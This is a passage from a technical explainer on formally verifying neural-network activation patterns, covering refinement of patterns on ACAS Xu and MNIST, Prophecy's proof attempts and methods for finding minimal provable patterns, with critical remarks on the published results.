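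Constraining so many neurons probably also helped the verifier. *Reluplex* reports that splitting on about 10% of the neurons often settled the status of all the others. The strengthened pattern fixes at least 48 of 300 neurons, or 16%, before the search starts. The comparison is loose, since a solver chooses its splits during the search and the pattern's neurons all come from one layer.

The team also looked for smaller, convex regions inside the original pattern. They took inputs that follow that pattern and recorded the status of all 250 neurons in layers 1 to 5. They proved 3,600 of the resulting patterns at an average of one minute each, or 60 hours of computing if the proofs run one after another. These patterns cover 5,532 inputs, which is about 1.5 per pattern and about 5% of the inputs that the layer pattern covers.

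For each of the 3,600, the team also computed a box of input ranges that lies inside its region. One box covers intruders between 39,688 and 60,760 feet away, within narrow ranges of angle and wider ranges of speed, and the network advises "clear of conflict" throughout. The team also computed boxes for some high-support patterns that they couldn't prove within 12 hours, so not every box comes with a guarantee. Domain experts confirmed that some of the properties found this way were new and valid.

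In another experiment, the team took a layer-2 pattern for "clear of conflict" and asked which parts of one input mattered. With the distance and both angles fixed at that input's values, the speeds of the two aircraft did not matter. The experts confirmed this property too.

### Using the proved pattern as a lemma

A proved pattern can also help with other proofs. Suppose we want to show that every input in a region A leads to an output B. If σ is a layer pattern, we can split the task in two:

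- every input in A follows σ
- every input that follows σ leads to B

Proving the first part requires only the network up to the pattern's layer. The second part doesn't involve A, so proving it once is enough for every property with the same B.

Strengthening σ makes the second part easier because fewer inputs follow the pattern, but it also makes the first part harder. Every input in A must now have the right status on more neurons, and a single wrong status is a counterexample. A refinement that fixes the second part can therefore make the first part fail.

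Gopinath and colleagues tried this on three safety properties, all requiring "clear of conflict" throughout some region. For each they chose the layer pattern that covered the most training inputs in the region, and each time it was the large layer-5 pattern:

| Property | Region, in outline | Training inputs in the region that follow the pattern | Direct check with Reluplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | distant, slow intruder and fast own aircraft | 195 of 195 | about 31 minutes |
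| 2 | intruder not directly ahead, almost all speeds | 5,276 of 7,618 | no answer after 12 hours |
| 3 | intruder to one side or behind, both aircraft fast | 256 of 441 | about 5 hours |

For Property 1, proving the strengthened pattern took five minutes and showing that the whole region follows it took two more, for a total of seven minutes, compared with 31 for the direct check. This total excludes the 4.5 minutes needed to learn trees for all the layers, but even with those included, the split proof took less than half as long as the direct check.

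The paper doesn't report how many regions would have worked equally well. Property 1 is a favourable case because its region is uniform. The whole region satisfies the strengthened pattern, so all its inputs agree on at least 48 neurons in layer 5.

Properties 2 and 3 were harder. The original pattern covers only 69% of the training inputs in Property 2's region and 58% in Property 3's, so the first half of the split is false before any strengthening and stays false after it. The lemma that worked for Property 1 therefore could not serve as the only intermediate step for these properties.

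Instead, the team divided each region. They took the training inputs that follow the layer-5 pattern and recorded the neuron statuses in layers 1 to 5. For each distinct combination of statuses, they checked that all inputs in the region with that combination lead to "clear of conflict". These checks are independent and ran in parallel. Each check leaves only the statuses of the 50 neurons in layer 6 undetermined, so it should be much easier than the original problem.

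This replaces one general lemma with many specific ones, and a complete proof must also cover all inputs in the region that have none of the recorded combinations. For Property 2, these include at least the 2,342 training inputs outside the layer-5 pattern. The original refinement no longer contributes much to the proof, and the layer pattern mainly helps to decide where to start.

Reluplex might still be able to prove Property 2 directly if given more than the 12 hours allowed in the table. *Reluplex* (2017) reports one proof for a single ACAS Xu network that took 180,288 seconds, or about 50 hours.

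Verifiers have become much faster since then. In the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues gave each tool 116 seconds for each of 186 ACAS Xu problems, and three tools solved them all. One, PyRAT, took less than three seconds for each of the first 42. The seven minutes for Property 1 was an improvement in 2019, but similar properties can now be verified directly in less time. The competition problems constrain only a network's inputs, so the results don't show how long a current tool would take to check the layer-5 pattern. A reusable lemma could still save time on networks too large for direct proofs.

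The ACAS Xu case shows that strengthening a failed candidate can produce a proved and useful one on a network with 300 neurons. It doesn't establish how often this happens. The team describes one pattern out of 6,084 in that layer, and picked it for its unusually high support. Even if they had picked it at random, one success in one attempt would be compatible with any success rate above about 5% at the 95% confidence level. They also didn't try other ways of choosing the neurons on the same pattern, so we don't know whether the unanimity step helped, or whether going straight to the signature of one input would have given the same proof with one fewer check.

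## When refinement stops and what has been proved

Refining a pattern can end in four ways. The verifier may prove the claim for a pattern that still covers many inputs, which is the aim. The procedure may discard the pattern, as the 2019 sequence does after its third failed check. The verifier may run out of time, or the procedure may keep narrowing the claim until it covers so few inputs that a proof is certain.

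The last three outcomes tell us little about the network. When a pattern is discarded, another strengthening of it might still have worked. For example, the 2019 sequence can discard {N11 on}, which has a valid strengthening. A timeout leaves the claim undecided. The fourth outcome is the most likely to mislead, because it also counts as a proof.

### Why a timeout is not a refutation

A proof usually takes more work than a refutation. The verifier splits the problem into cases by neuron status and can stop as soon as it finds a real violation in one of them. To prove a claim, it must rule out violations in every case, so it can easily time out even when the claim is true.

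Reluplex timed out on property 2 of the aircraft system ACAS Xu, although the property is true. Gopinath and colleagues proved it by dividing the property's input region into parts. The parts based on training inputs took about an hour to check. They covered the rest with parallel checks, the longest of which took 2 hours and 10 minutes.

Whether a claim times out also depends on the tool. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists 1,493 proofs by the winner, α,β-CROWN, and 1,382 by the runner-up, NeuralSAT. Both tools attempted all 16 benchmarks in the main track, on the same type of machine, so NeuralSAT did not prove at least 111 of the claims that α,β-CROWN proved.

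A timeout may be weak evidence that a candidate constraint is true. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all candidates are true, and that a verifier times out on 40% of the true ones but only 20% of the false ones because it finds most counterexamples quickly. Two thirds of the candidates that time out are then true. The real ratio depends on the verifier and the network. Some counterexamples are hard to find, though. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) points out that a search that greedily follows the most suspicious cases can miss violations elsewhere.

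Some procedures treat a timeout as if the verifier had found a counterexample. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* does this when looking for a small set of input features that guarantees a prediction. This is a safe way to choose the next step because it never accepts an unproved claim, but a claim that times out may still be true.

A genuine counterexample shows that the claim is false, so the claim has to be narrowed. After a timeout, one can keep the claim, split its region into parts and prove each part separately. The same 2026 paper tested splitting on 680 queries about a spacecraft docking controller, using Marabou. The verifier settled 189 of them without splitting. The other 491 exceeded the initial five-second limit, but the verifier settled them all once it could halve the region repeatedly and spend longer on each part. The average was 44 seconds per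 query.

That system has only four dimensions, which makes splitting unusually effective. Halving the range of every pixel in a 784-pixel digit image would give 2^784 parts, so for images one would have to split only a few pixels or split on neurons instead.

### Prophecy's three attempts

The 2025 paper on Prophecy replaces the 2019 sequence with a procedure that it lists as Algorithm 2. The tool selects a rule and makes up to three attempts to prove it with Marabou:

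1. Bound each network input, and each value in the rule's layer, by the smallest and largest values among the supporting inputs.
2. If that fails, fix the layer's values to those of one supporting input.
3. If that fails too, fix the network's input to that supporting input as well.

The paper notes that the third attempt must succeed, so the algorithm always terminates. By then, the claim covers only one input, on which the network is already known to satisfy the postcondition.

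This guarantee is convenient for a tool, but it isn't evidence for the rule. Any rule that holds for one supporting input would eventually pass, however often it fails on other inputs, whereas the 2019 sequence can reject a pattern.

The first two attempts are also stricter than the corresponding 2019 steps. If a neuron is on for all supporting inputs, its smallest value among them is positive, so the first attempt's bounds keep it on. If it is off for all of them, its largest value is zero, so the bounds keep it off. The first attempt therefore includes every constraint of the unanimity step and also limits how large each value can be and which inputs count. The second attempt fixes the full layer signature, as the signature step does, and also fixes the exact values.

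### What the first attempt covers

The first attempt's bounds contain only inputs that follow the rule, but they leave out many others that do. In the small network, leaving these out is enough for a proof of a false rule to succeed.

The pattern {N11 on} has three supporting inputs:

| Input | N11 | N12 |
|---|---|---|
| (0, −1) | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, −1) | 2 | 0 |

The first attempt restricts x1 to [0, 1], x2 to [−1, 0], N11 to [1, 2], and N12 to [0, 1]. These bounds describe a triangle whose corners are the three supporting inputs. Inside it, the sum entering N21 is at least 0.5·1 − 0.2·1 = 0.3, and the sum entering N22 is at most −0.5·1 + 0.1·1 = −0.4. The network therefore predicts class 1 everywhere in the triangle, and the attempt succeeds.

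The rule "if N11 is on, class 1 wins" is still false. The counterexample (4, 3) lies outside the triangle, so the verifier never checks it. Someone who reads only that the rule has been proved would wrongly conclude that it also holds outside the triangle.

The bounds have an advantage over on/off statuses because they keep (1, 0) and exclude (4, 3), which no first-layer pattern can do. But they also exclude (2, −2), even though class 1 wins there and the proved pattern {N11 on, N12 off} covers it. That pattern covers an infinite wedge, while the triangle the bounds allow has an area of one half.

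How much the box leaves out in practice depends on the number of supporting inputs, n. The estimate used for the unanimity step works here too, except that each pixel or neuron value can now fall either below or above its range. If the box bounds d of these values, the next input lies outside it with probability at most 2d/(n + 1).

Prophecy's rule for the digit 5 has 4,332 supporting images. With 784 pixels and ten values in the layer, the limit is 1,588/4,333, or about 37%. Prophecy's rule for the digit 2 has only 917 supporting images, so the limit is above 100% and guarantees nothing. Both limits are probably far too pessimistic, because many pixels are black in some of the images and white in others, so the box doesn't restrict them, and pixels near the edge are nearly always black.

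It is better to measure a proved region's coverage than to bound it. The documentation for NASA's *DNN-Prophecy*, the tool's public code, describes an option to supply data for calculating the "coverage of regions with proofs". If the first attempt succeeds, coverage on the training data is already known, because the box is built to contain every supporting input. Checking whether the box is too tight therefore requires new data.

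### Why the later attempts are trivial

In a plain feed-forward network, each layer's values depend only on those of the layer before. The network's output is therefore F(X) = g(h(X)), where h(X) is the values in the rule's layer and g is the calculation the remaining layers perform. If the second attempt fixes the rule's layer to its values for a supporting input X0, every input it covers satisfies h(X) = h(X0), and therefore F(X) = F(X0).

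All of these inputs give the same output as X0, and that output satisfies the postcondition. Running the network once on X0 proves as much as the verifier does. The third attempt shouldn't be necessary.

Infinitely many inputs can still share a layer's values. For example, the input (1, −1) gives N11 = 2 and N12 = 0. If nothing else limits the inputs, those with these values are the points on the line x2 = x1 − 2 with x1 ≤ 1. An input drawn at random from the plane has zero probability of being one of them.

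The argument fails for networks with connections that bypass the layer, because the layer's values no longer determine the output. A solver might also time out before it detects that the answer is already determined.

Rounding is a subtler problem. Prophecy reads neuron values from a model in Keras format and gives Marabou a copy in ONNX format. If the two versions compute slightly different values, there may be no input for which the ONNX copy produces exactly the recorded ones. The query would then be unsatisfiable even if the postcondition is false, unless the solver's tolerance absorbs the difference. Such discrepancies do occur, and Kaulen and colleagues found that the same input can give different outputs on different hardware. Removing the output condition from the query tests for an empty proof. The verifier should then find an input, and if it reports that there is none, the original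 proof is not evidence that the network satisfies the postcondition.

What "proved" means depends on which attempt succeeds. A proof on the first attempt covers a region around many observed inputs, while a proof on the second or third is a calculation that someone could have done without a verifier.

### Partial proofs on MNIST

Marabou fully proved Prophecy's rule for the digit 5 on the first attempt, in 15 seconds. For Prophecy's other digit rule, which covers 2, the queries about 0, 1 and 3 timed out.

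The result for 5 was fast largely because of the choice of layer. The rule's conditions on the class scores already exclude eight of the nine rivals, so Marabou can dismiss those queries without using the network's weights. Only the query about 9 could have required substantial computation.

The result for 2 is incomplete, but it fully proves a weaker postcondition. Within the box, the network never gives a digit from 4 to 9 a higher score than 2, though 0, 1 and 3 are still allowed as alternatives. This would be enough for an application where confusing 2 with those three digits is harmless. In an aircraft system, for example, a rule for "weak left" that excluded both right turns would guarantee that the aircraft never gets an instruction to turn the wrong way, even if the query about "strong left" timed out.

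The value of a partial proof depends on which rivals have not been ruled out. Easy rivals tend to be ruled out first, and the ones that time out may be those the network confuses with the right answer. The MNIST run doesn't show whether this is true of 0, 1 and 3.

Partial proofs also save work later. If someone narrows the box for the digit 2, the six rivals already excluded remain excluded, and only the other three queries need to be rerun.

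Even those three can reuse earlier work. While searching, a verifier finds combinations of neuron statuses that can't lead to a violation. The method in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* stores these combinations and reuses them in narrower queries, including after a timeout. On the spacecraft queries, this made verification 1.9 times as fast on average as splitting without reuse. The combinations don't automatically carry over from one rival to another, because each rival has a different output condition.

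These proofs have a small gap. The queries printed in the 2025 paper test whether a rival does strictly better, so ruling that out still allows a tie. In the small network, such a query would miss the tie at (2, 1). Proving a strict win requires a query that also covers ties.

### What a failed proof still provides

Unlike a timeout, a counterexample provides a new input to study. Gopinath and colleagues suggested in 2019 that counterexamples may be adversarial examples, partly because they lie close to inputs the network handles correctly. Their paper shows several counterexamples for a digit-recognition network next to the original images.

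However, two inputs can follow the same pattern and still be far apart. In the small network, (4, 3) is about 4.2 units from the nearest supporting input, (1, 0), while no two supporting inputs are more than 1.5 apart. There is a violation only about 0.39 units from (1, 0), where the scores tie, but a verifier can return any input that meets its constraints, not just the nearest. In the 2025 paper, closeness instead means that the values in the rule's layer are close. On/off patterns don't guarantee that either, since N12 is 1 at (1, 0) and 7 at (4, 3).

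Counterexamples from Prophecy's first attempt should resemble the data more, because each pixel and each neuron value must stay within the observed range. They may still not look like digits, since the ranges restrict each pixel separately and allow combinations of pixel values that no real image has. Before calling a counterexample adversarial, one should measure its distance from the supporting inputs and check whether a person would give it the same label as those inputs.

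A genuine counterexample inside the box also refutes the original rule, because every input in the box satisfies the rule's constraints. But a proof for the box doesn't prove the original rule, as the triangle example showed.

These inputs can also serve as test cases for later versions of the network, or as data for relearning the rules or retraining the network. They show which rival class is involved, so a developer can examine that specific confusion.

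### What to report

A claim that a rule has been proved should come with at least four facts: the attempt that succeeded, the remaining support, the region covered and the rival classes excluded. Here they are for the cases discussed so far, with the small network treated as Prophecy would treat it:

| Rule | Attempt or step | Remaining support | Region covered | Rivals excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
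| Small network, {N11 on} | first attempt | 3 of 3 | triangle between the three inputs | the only one |
| MNIST, digit 5 | first attempt | 4,332 of 4,332 | part of a box around those images | all nine |
| MNIST, digit 2 | first attempt, incomplete | 917 of 917 | part of a box around those images | 4 to 9, with 0, 1 and 3 open |
| ACAS Xu, layer-5 pattern (2019) | two refinement steps | not stated, at least 195 | all inputs that follow the strengthened pattern | all four |

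Remaining support never changes in a first attempt, so it doesn't measure how restrictive that attempt is. After a second attempt, it is the number of inputs with exactly the same layer values, which will often be one. A useful fifth fact is the share of new inputs following the rule that fall within the proved region.

The name and version of the verifier matter too. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer point out in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* that a "satisfiable" answer comes with a counterexample that others can check, while an "unsatisfiable" answer comes with no evidence. They add that researchers have repeatedly found verifiers that declared unsafe networks safe. For the same reason, when two tools disagreed, the 2025 competition put the burden of proof on the tool that reported a violation.

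Small numerical differences can change which answers count as correct. Kaulen and colleagues scored the 2025 competition twice, first requiring counterexamples to violate the specification exactly and then allowing a tolerance of one millionth. Under the second rule, the number of proofs credited to the tool SobolBox fell from 1,122 to 740, and its count of incorrect results rose by the same number, 382. A proof with a tiny margin may therefore not hold on different hardware or with different rounding.

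Prophecy's documentation doesn't list an option to stop after the first attempt, so users should check which attempt produced a proof. Gopinath and colleagues demonstrated the tool at the software engineering conference ICSE in April 2026, and they mention no change to the proving procedure in their abstract. As of November 2025, NASA had not published a numbered release, so anyone reporting a result should record the exact version of the code they used.

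## Finding which neurons a pattern needs

Gopinath and colleagues constrained 48 of the 50 neurons in a layer to get their ACAS Xu proof, and they don't report whether fewer would have been enough. Every unnecessary constraint can exclude inputs that the network handles correctly. One way to find the necessary constraints is to add them only when they are needed to rule out a counterexample. Another is to start with a pattern that is too strict and remove constraints as long as the proof still succeeds.

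### Disagreement sets

To keep all of a pattern's supporting inputs, we can only add constraints on unanimous neurons. A counterexample's disagreement set is the set of unanimous neurons on which it differs from the supporting inputs. To exclude the counterexample, the new pattern must constrain at least one neuron from this set.

With several counterexamples, the pattern needs at least one neuron from each disagreement set. Mathematicians call such a selection a hitting set. Here is an example with four unanimous neurons:

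| | A | B | C | D | Disagreement set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs to keep | on | on | on | on | |
| Counterexample 1 | off | off | on | on | A, B |
| Counterexample 2 | off | on | off | on | A, C |
| Counterexample 3 | off | on | on | off | A, D |

Constraining neuron A excludes all three counterexamples. Constraining B, C and D together also excludes them, but leaving out any of these neurons would readmit at least one counterexample. Neither hitting set contains a superfluous neuron, but the second is larger.

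The new pattern excludes the known counterexamples, but there may be others, so we run the verifier on it. If the verifier returns another counterexample, we add its disagreement set to the list, choose a new hitting set and run the verifier again. Each new counterexample follows the current pattern, so its disagreement set shares no neuron with the current hitting set. The hitting set does share a neuron with every earlier disagreement set, so the new one must differ from them all. There are only finitely many sets of neurons, so the loop ends as long as the verifier always reaches an answer. It ends either with a proof or with a counterexample whose disagreement set is empty.

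If we choose a smallest hitting set every time, the loop also finds the smallest provable pattern that keeps all the supporting inputs. Any such pattern must exclude every counterexample found so far, so it can't have fewer constraints than the smallest hitting set. Finding that set is NP-complete, but *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) notes that modern solvers can often do it efficiently. The verifier calls probably take more time, because each new counterexample requires another one.

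### When no neuron in the layer differs

If a counterexample has the same layer signature as a supporting input, its disagreement set in that layer is empty. This happens with (4, 3) and (1, 0) in the first layer of the small network. We can give up (1, 0), use numerical thresholds or move to another layer.

After we drop (1, 0), N12 is off for both remaining inputs, so the disagreement set of (4, 3) becomes {N12}. Another violation, (−1, 0), has both neurons off, so its disagreement set is {N11}. Both constraints are therefore necessary, and {N11 on, N12 off} is the only first-layer pattern that keeps both inputs and makes the claim true.

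Thresholds can keep all three inputs, for example by requiring N11 to be at least 1 and N12 to be at most 2. The sum entering N21 is then at least 0.5·1 − 0.2·2 = 0.1, and the sum entering N22 is at most −0.5·1 + 0.1·2 = −0.3, so the network predicts class 1 for every input that meets these conditions. But these thresholds exclude small inputs such as (0.1, −0.1), which {N11 on, N12 off} covers.

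The second layer works better here. All three supporting inputs have N21 on and N22 off, while (4, 3) has the reverse, so its disagreement set is {N21, N22}. Suppose we pick N22. The verifier can then refute {N22 off} with (2, 1), where both neurons are off and the scores tie. The disagreement set of (2, 1) is {N21}, so the smallest hitting set is now {N21}. The pattern {N21 on} is provable, because N22 is always off when N21 is on, which makes y1 positive and y2 negative. The 2019 paper's pattern for this layer, {N21 on, N22 off}, therefore doesn't need the constraint on N22.

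### Removing constraints one at a time

A proved pattern is minimal if we can't drop any of its constraints without losing the proof. Gopinath and colleagues look for minimal patterns with a procedure that they call iterative relaxation:

1. Take an input that satisfies the postcondition and constrain every neuron in the network to its status for that input. Check the claim.
2. Free all the neurons in the last hidden layer and check again. If the proof succeeds, free the layer before it, and continue until a proof fails. Restore the layer whose removal caused the failure, which they call the critical layer.
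3. Free the neurons in the critical layer one by one. After each, run the verifier, and restore the constraint if the proof fails.

This search takes at most n + m verifier calls, where n is the number of layers and m is the number of neurons in the largest layer. For the input (1, −1) in the small network, it takes five calls, with one for the full signature, two for the layers and two for the neurons in the first layer. The limit for this network is 4 + 2 = 6 calls, because the paper includes the input and output layers in its count. For the ACAS Xu network, the limit is 8 + 50 = 58 calls, compared with 301 for checking the full signature and then each of the 300 neurons.

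The procedure keeps the constraints on every neuron in the layers before the critical one, so the final pattern always defines a convex region. This pattern is minimal only among patterns of this kind. Starting from (1, −1), the procedure ends at {N11 on, N12 off}. It can't reach {N21 on}, which has fewer constraints and also covers (1, 0), because it never frees the first layer while constraining the second.

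The number of constraints the procedure can remove depends heavily on the starting input. In the digit-recognition network with ten layers of ten neurons, 748 images follow one pattern for the digit 6, which is left with constraints on only the first layer and two neurons in the second. One pattern for the digit 5 still constrains all neurons in the first five layers and two in the sixth, and only one image follows it.

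A single pass over the constraints is enough to reach a minimal pattern. If removing a constraint makes the claim false, removing it would still make the claim false after we drop other constraints, so we never need to try it again.

Hadad and colleagues prove the general version of this result for circuits, which are parts of a network that reproduce its behaviour when the rest is held at fixed values. Their proof requires monotonicity, meaning that adding components never breaks a working circuit. Without monotonicity, a pass can stop too early. In one of their examples, two of three components cancel each other out, so removing either one breaks the circuit but removing both does not. This can't happen with patterns, because adding a constraint never makes a true claim false.

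The same method works for explanations based on inputs. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) looks for a minimal set of input features whose values, when fixed, guarantee a prediction, and calls a verifier repeatedly to make sure that none is superfluous.

### Why the order of removal matters

Consider a network with one hidden layer and two neurons, A = ReLU(x1) and B = ReLU(x2), whose scores are y1 = A + B and y2 = 0. Class 1 wins if either neuron is on. It doesn't win at (−1, −1), where both are off and the scores tie. Let's start from the signature of (1, 1), which is {A on, B on}:

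- If we try to drop A first, the proof succeeds, and B must then stay. The result is {B on}.
- If we try to drop B first, the result is {A on}.

Both patterns are minimal, but they cover different inputs. If a data set has 1,000 inputs with x1 > 0 and ten with x2 > 0, the order of two verifier calls changes the measured support by a factor of 100.

The order in which we try to drop constraints can also change how many we keep. Suppose the three counterexamples in the earlier table represent every way the claim can fail. If we start with all four neurons constrained and drop A first, we end up with B, C and D. If we try B, C and D first, we can drop all three and keep only A.

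The result is guaranteed to be minimal whatever order is used within a layer, but the order can change which minimal result is found. Gopinath and colleagues write that the exact order doesn't matter because the conditions are independent, which is true only of the guarantee. In the first layer of their example, the order makes no difference because both constraints are necessary.

It would make sense to start with the constraint that excludes the largest number of correctly handled inputs in the data. We can count these inputs without calling the verifier.

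### Starting from a vote

*Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses patterns that can include neurons from anywhere in the network. Its basic algorithm, Coarsen, starts with a strict pattern for a class and checks whether the verifier can prove it. If not, Coarsen returns nothing. Otherwise, it tries dropping each constraint in turn and puts it back if the proof then fails.

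The starting pattern is the kind that Geng and colleagues used in their earlier work, with the threshold δ. The pattern includes a neuron's status if at least a fraction δ of the class's training inputs share it. If δ is below 1, the pattern can include a status that some of these inputs don't have, and it then excludes those inputs.

The algorithm holds a separate vote for each neuron, so the excluded images add up across constraints. At δ = 0.99, each constraint excludes at most 1% of a digit's training images, but the 751 constraints in the pattern for the digit 0 together exclude 20.5%. The earlier paper calls a pattern δ-relaxed if at least a share δ of the class's inputs follow it. Only 79.5% of the images follow this pattern, so it isn't 0.99-relaxed by that definition, though Geng and colleagues describe their voting algorithm as approximate.

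Starting with too many constraints makes the first proof more likely to succeed, and Coarsen can then recover some of the excluded inputs. The 2024 paper also describes Refine, which works in the other direction. It tries all patterns with one constraint, then all patterns with two, and so on, until the verifier proves a pattern. This finds the smallest provable pattern, but the number of patterns to try grows quickly. With 102 possible constraints, there are over 83 million combinations of five.

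The 2024 paper defines a minimal pattern as the provable pattern with the fewest constraints, but Coarsen isn't guaranteed to find that pattern. The published version, *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2025), corrects this and notes that there may be several minimal patterns.

### Two faster methods

StochCoarsen tries to drop several constraints with one verifier call. In each round, it keeps each remaining constraint with probability θ and drops the others. If the verifier can still prove the claim, StochCoarsen continues from the smaller pattern.

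If s of the constraints are necessary, a round keeps all of them with probability θ^s. Dropping too many constraints at once therefore almost always fails, while dropping too few saves little. Geng and colleagues recommend θ = e^(−1/s), which gives every round a success probability of at least about 37%. For a starting pattern with n constraints, they show that the expected number of calls is at most about e·s·ln(n) + s + 1. In practice, s isn't known in advance.

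OptAdvPrune avoids the verifier until the end:

1. Take the starting pattern for the class.
2. For each input in the data, use standard attack methods to search for a similar input that the network misclassifies.
3. Compare the signature of each of these adversarial examples with the starting pattern, and collect every constrained neuron whose status differs.
4. Keep the constraints on the collected neurons and drop all others. Run the verifier on the result. If it can't prove the claim, generate more adversarial examples and repeat.

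OptAdvPrune takes the union of the disagreement sets, whereas a hitting set needs only one neuron from each. In the earlier table, the union is {A, B, C, D}, although A alone would be enough. The union also gives no protection against violations that the attacks didn't find.

### Results on breast cancer data and MNIST

Geng and colleagues tested the three methods on two networks, with Marabou as the verifier. One classifies cases from the Wisconsin breast cancer data set and has four layers of 32 neurons. The other recognises MNIST digits and has four layers of 256. They used δ = 0.95 for the first and δ = 0.99 for the second:

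| Network and class | Method | Constraints | Verifier calls | Test inputs of the class covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, label 0 | starting pattern | 102 | 1 | 81.40% |
| | Coarsen | 31 | 102 | 95.35% |
| | StochCoarsen | 42 | 47 | 92.34% |
| | OptAdvPrune | 61 | 1 | 89.37% |
| MNIST, digit 0 | starting pattern | 751 | 1 | 71.51% |
| | Coarsen | 480 | 751 | 98.78% |
| | StochCoarsen | 532 | 33 | 93.01% |
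| | OptAdvPrune | 618 | 15 | 81.32% |

On the breast cancer network, Coarsen removed 70% of the constraints for one label and reduced them from 93 to 32 for the other. It removed 36% of the constraints for the digit 0, and reduced them from 745 to 491 for the digit 1 and from 712 to 506 for the digit 4.

On MNIST, Coarsen's pattern for the digit 0 covers 968 of that digit's 980 test images, about 270 more than the starting pattern. The gain on the breast cancer data is less certain because the test set is small. The percentages are consistent with 43 test cases with label 0, of which the starting pattern would cover 35 and Coarsen's pattern 41. The figures for StochCoarsen and OptAdvPrune don't correspond to whole numbers of cases, so they may be averages over several runs.

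The 2024 appendix gives results for the remaining digits, but these look unreliable. The constraint and call counts for 0, 1 and 4 are repeated exactly for 2, 3 and 5, and again for 7, 8 and 9. This is very unlikely to be a coincidence, and someone probably copied the numbers by mistake.

Geng and colleagues also estimate that the regions have grown in volume by a factor of 10^5 for both breast cancer labels and by factors between 10^6 and 10^9 for the three digits. These increases are less dramatic than they sound, because volume grows very quickly with the number of dimensions. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so a box that is 2.4% wider in every dimension has about 10^8 times the volume. The estimate is also rough, because it measures how far each pixel of one training image can change by itself before the pattern fails. Changing several pixels together by those amounts could still leave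 the region.

An illustration with ACAS Xu shows a two-dimensional slice of the inputs for which the advisory is "weak left". In the published version, dropping a few constraints increases the share of this area that the proof covers from 21.37% to 54.43%.

### What the solver's time limit does to minimality

Geng and colleagues gave Marabou five minutes for each query and kept the constraint if it timed out, so a faster verifier or a longer limit might remove some of the 480 constraints in the pattern for the digit 0. Coarsen may have kept a larger share of constraints on MNIST partly because of these timeouts and partly because the task needs more neurons, but the published results don't separate the two causes.

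Raising the time limit could add many hours to the running time. At five minutes per query, Coarsen's 751 calls for the digit 0 can already take up to 63 hours.

Geng and colleagues state that StochCoarsen learns a minimal pattern, but the reported runs made too few calls to establish this. To show that a constraint is necessary, we need an input that breaks the claim and violates that constraint but no other constraint in the pattern, so each counterexample can show this for only one constraint. The pattern for the digit 0 has 532 constraints, which would require at least 532 counterexamples, but StochCoarsen made 33 calls. For the second breast cancer label, it made 41 calls and returned 45 constraints. These patterns have proofs, but further calls might show that some of their constraints are unnecessary.

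The runs can't have used the recommended θ either. With s = 480, StochCoarsen would drop about 1.6 of the 751 constraints per round, or roughly 50 in 33 rounds, even if every round succeeded. The reported run dropped 219, so its settings must have dropped more constraints per round, and we can infer little about it from the theoretical bound.

For these networks, with 31 of 102 constraints necessary, that bound is about 420 calls, four times as many as Coarsen needs. Random removal has a better guarantee than Coarsen only if a small fraction of the constraints is necessary. Still, an aggressive version can work well in practice. On the digit 0, StochCoarsen used less than 5% of Coarsen's calls and lost about six percentage points of coverage.

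### Does OptAdvPrune give an upper bound?

Geng and colleagues describe OptAdvPrune's result as an upper bound on the essential neurons, but they define "essential" inconsistently. They first call a neuron essential if every minimal pattern contains it, and then define the set of essential neurons as those in at least one minimal pattern. In the example where either A or B is enough, neither neuron is essential in the first sense, but both are essential in the second.

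Under the second definition, the claim would be true if OptAdvPrune had access to every violation of the property being verified. For each constraint in a minimal pattern, some input violates the property and breaks only that constraint, since otherwise we could drop the constraint. That input's disagreement set would add the constraint's neuron to the collection. But the attacks find only a sample of violations, and they search close to the data.

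In the breast cancer results, OptAdvPrune found only 25 of the 31 neurons that Coarsen kept for label 0, and 25 of 32 for the other label. Coarsen may have kept some of the missing neurons only because of a timeout. Any others have violations that the attacks missed. So the set of neurons OptAdvPrune finds isn't a reliable upper bound on the neurons that minimal patterns use.

Once the verifier has proved the claim for OptAdvPrune's 61 constraints, we know the smallest provable pattern has at most 61 constraints. The bound depends on this proof, so OptAdvPrune can't provide one for networks that are too large to verify.

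In the 2024 version, the text gives 43 neurons for label 0 and 39 for label 1, but the table gives 61 and 54. The published version has 61 and 54 in both places, so the lower numbers are probably left over from an earlier run.

Even so, adversarial examples help find useful neurons. OptAdvPrune's 61 constraints include 25 of Coarsen's 31, whereas 61 picked at random from the 102 would include about 18 or 19 on average. OptAdvPrune's pattern is therefore a reasonable starting point for Coarsen, as Geng and colleagues suggest for cases where the verifier can't prove the pattern. If the verifier can prove it, Coarsen could start from 61 constraints instead of 102 and save 41 calls. But OptAdvPrune may already have dropped the neurons that lead to the smallest pattern.

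### Patterns for VGG-19

OptAdvPrune produces its estimates without a verifier, so Geng and colleagues could also apply it to VGG-19, an image classifier far too large for current verifiers. They looked for patterns among the 8,192 neurons in its fully connected layers for the five largest ImageNet classes, but the patterns they found are unproven.

The method removed few constraints here. It reduced the pattern for box turtles from 1,978 constraints to 1,863, and the pattern for Labrador retrievers from 691 to 661.

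Removing constraints from a pattern cannot lower its coverage, which is the share of test images that follow the pattern. But the reported coverage for acorn squash fell from 29.23% to 25.68% after the method removed 180 constraints, and for confectionery shops it fell from 33.84% to 23.07%. Either the figures contain errors or the two patterns in each pair come from different starting points.

As evidence that the patterns are meaningful, Geng and colleagues selected some correctly classified images and generated 100 adversarial examples from each image with each attack method. None of these examples followed the pattern for the image's class. However, they used the same two attack methods to choose the neurons, so the test favours the patterns that OptAdvPrune produced. The patterns also cover only about 40% of the training images of their class on average, so an adversarial example's failure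 to follow one is weaker evidence.

They also compared heat maps of the image regions that influence the prediction, and found that ignoring all neurons outside the pattern hardly changed the maps. This suggests that the selected neurons carry much of the relevant information, but it doesn't show that their on/off statuses guarantee the prediction.

### Work since then

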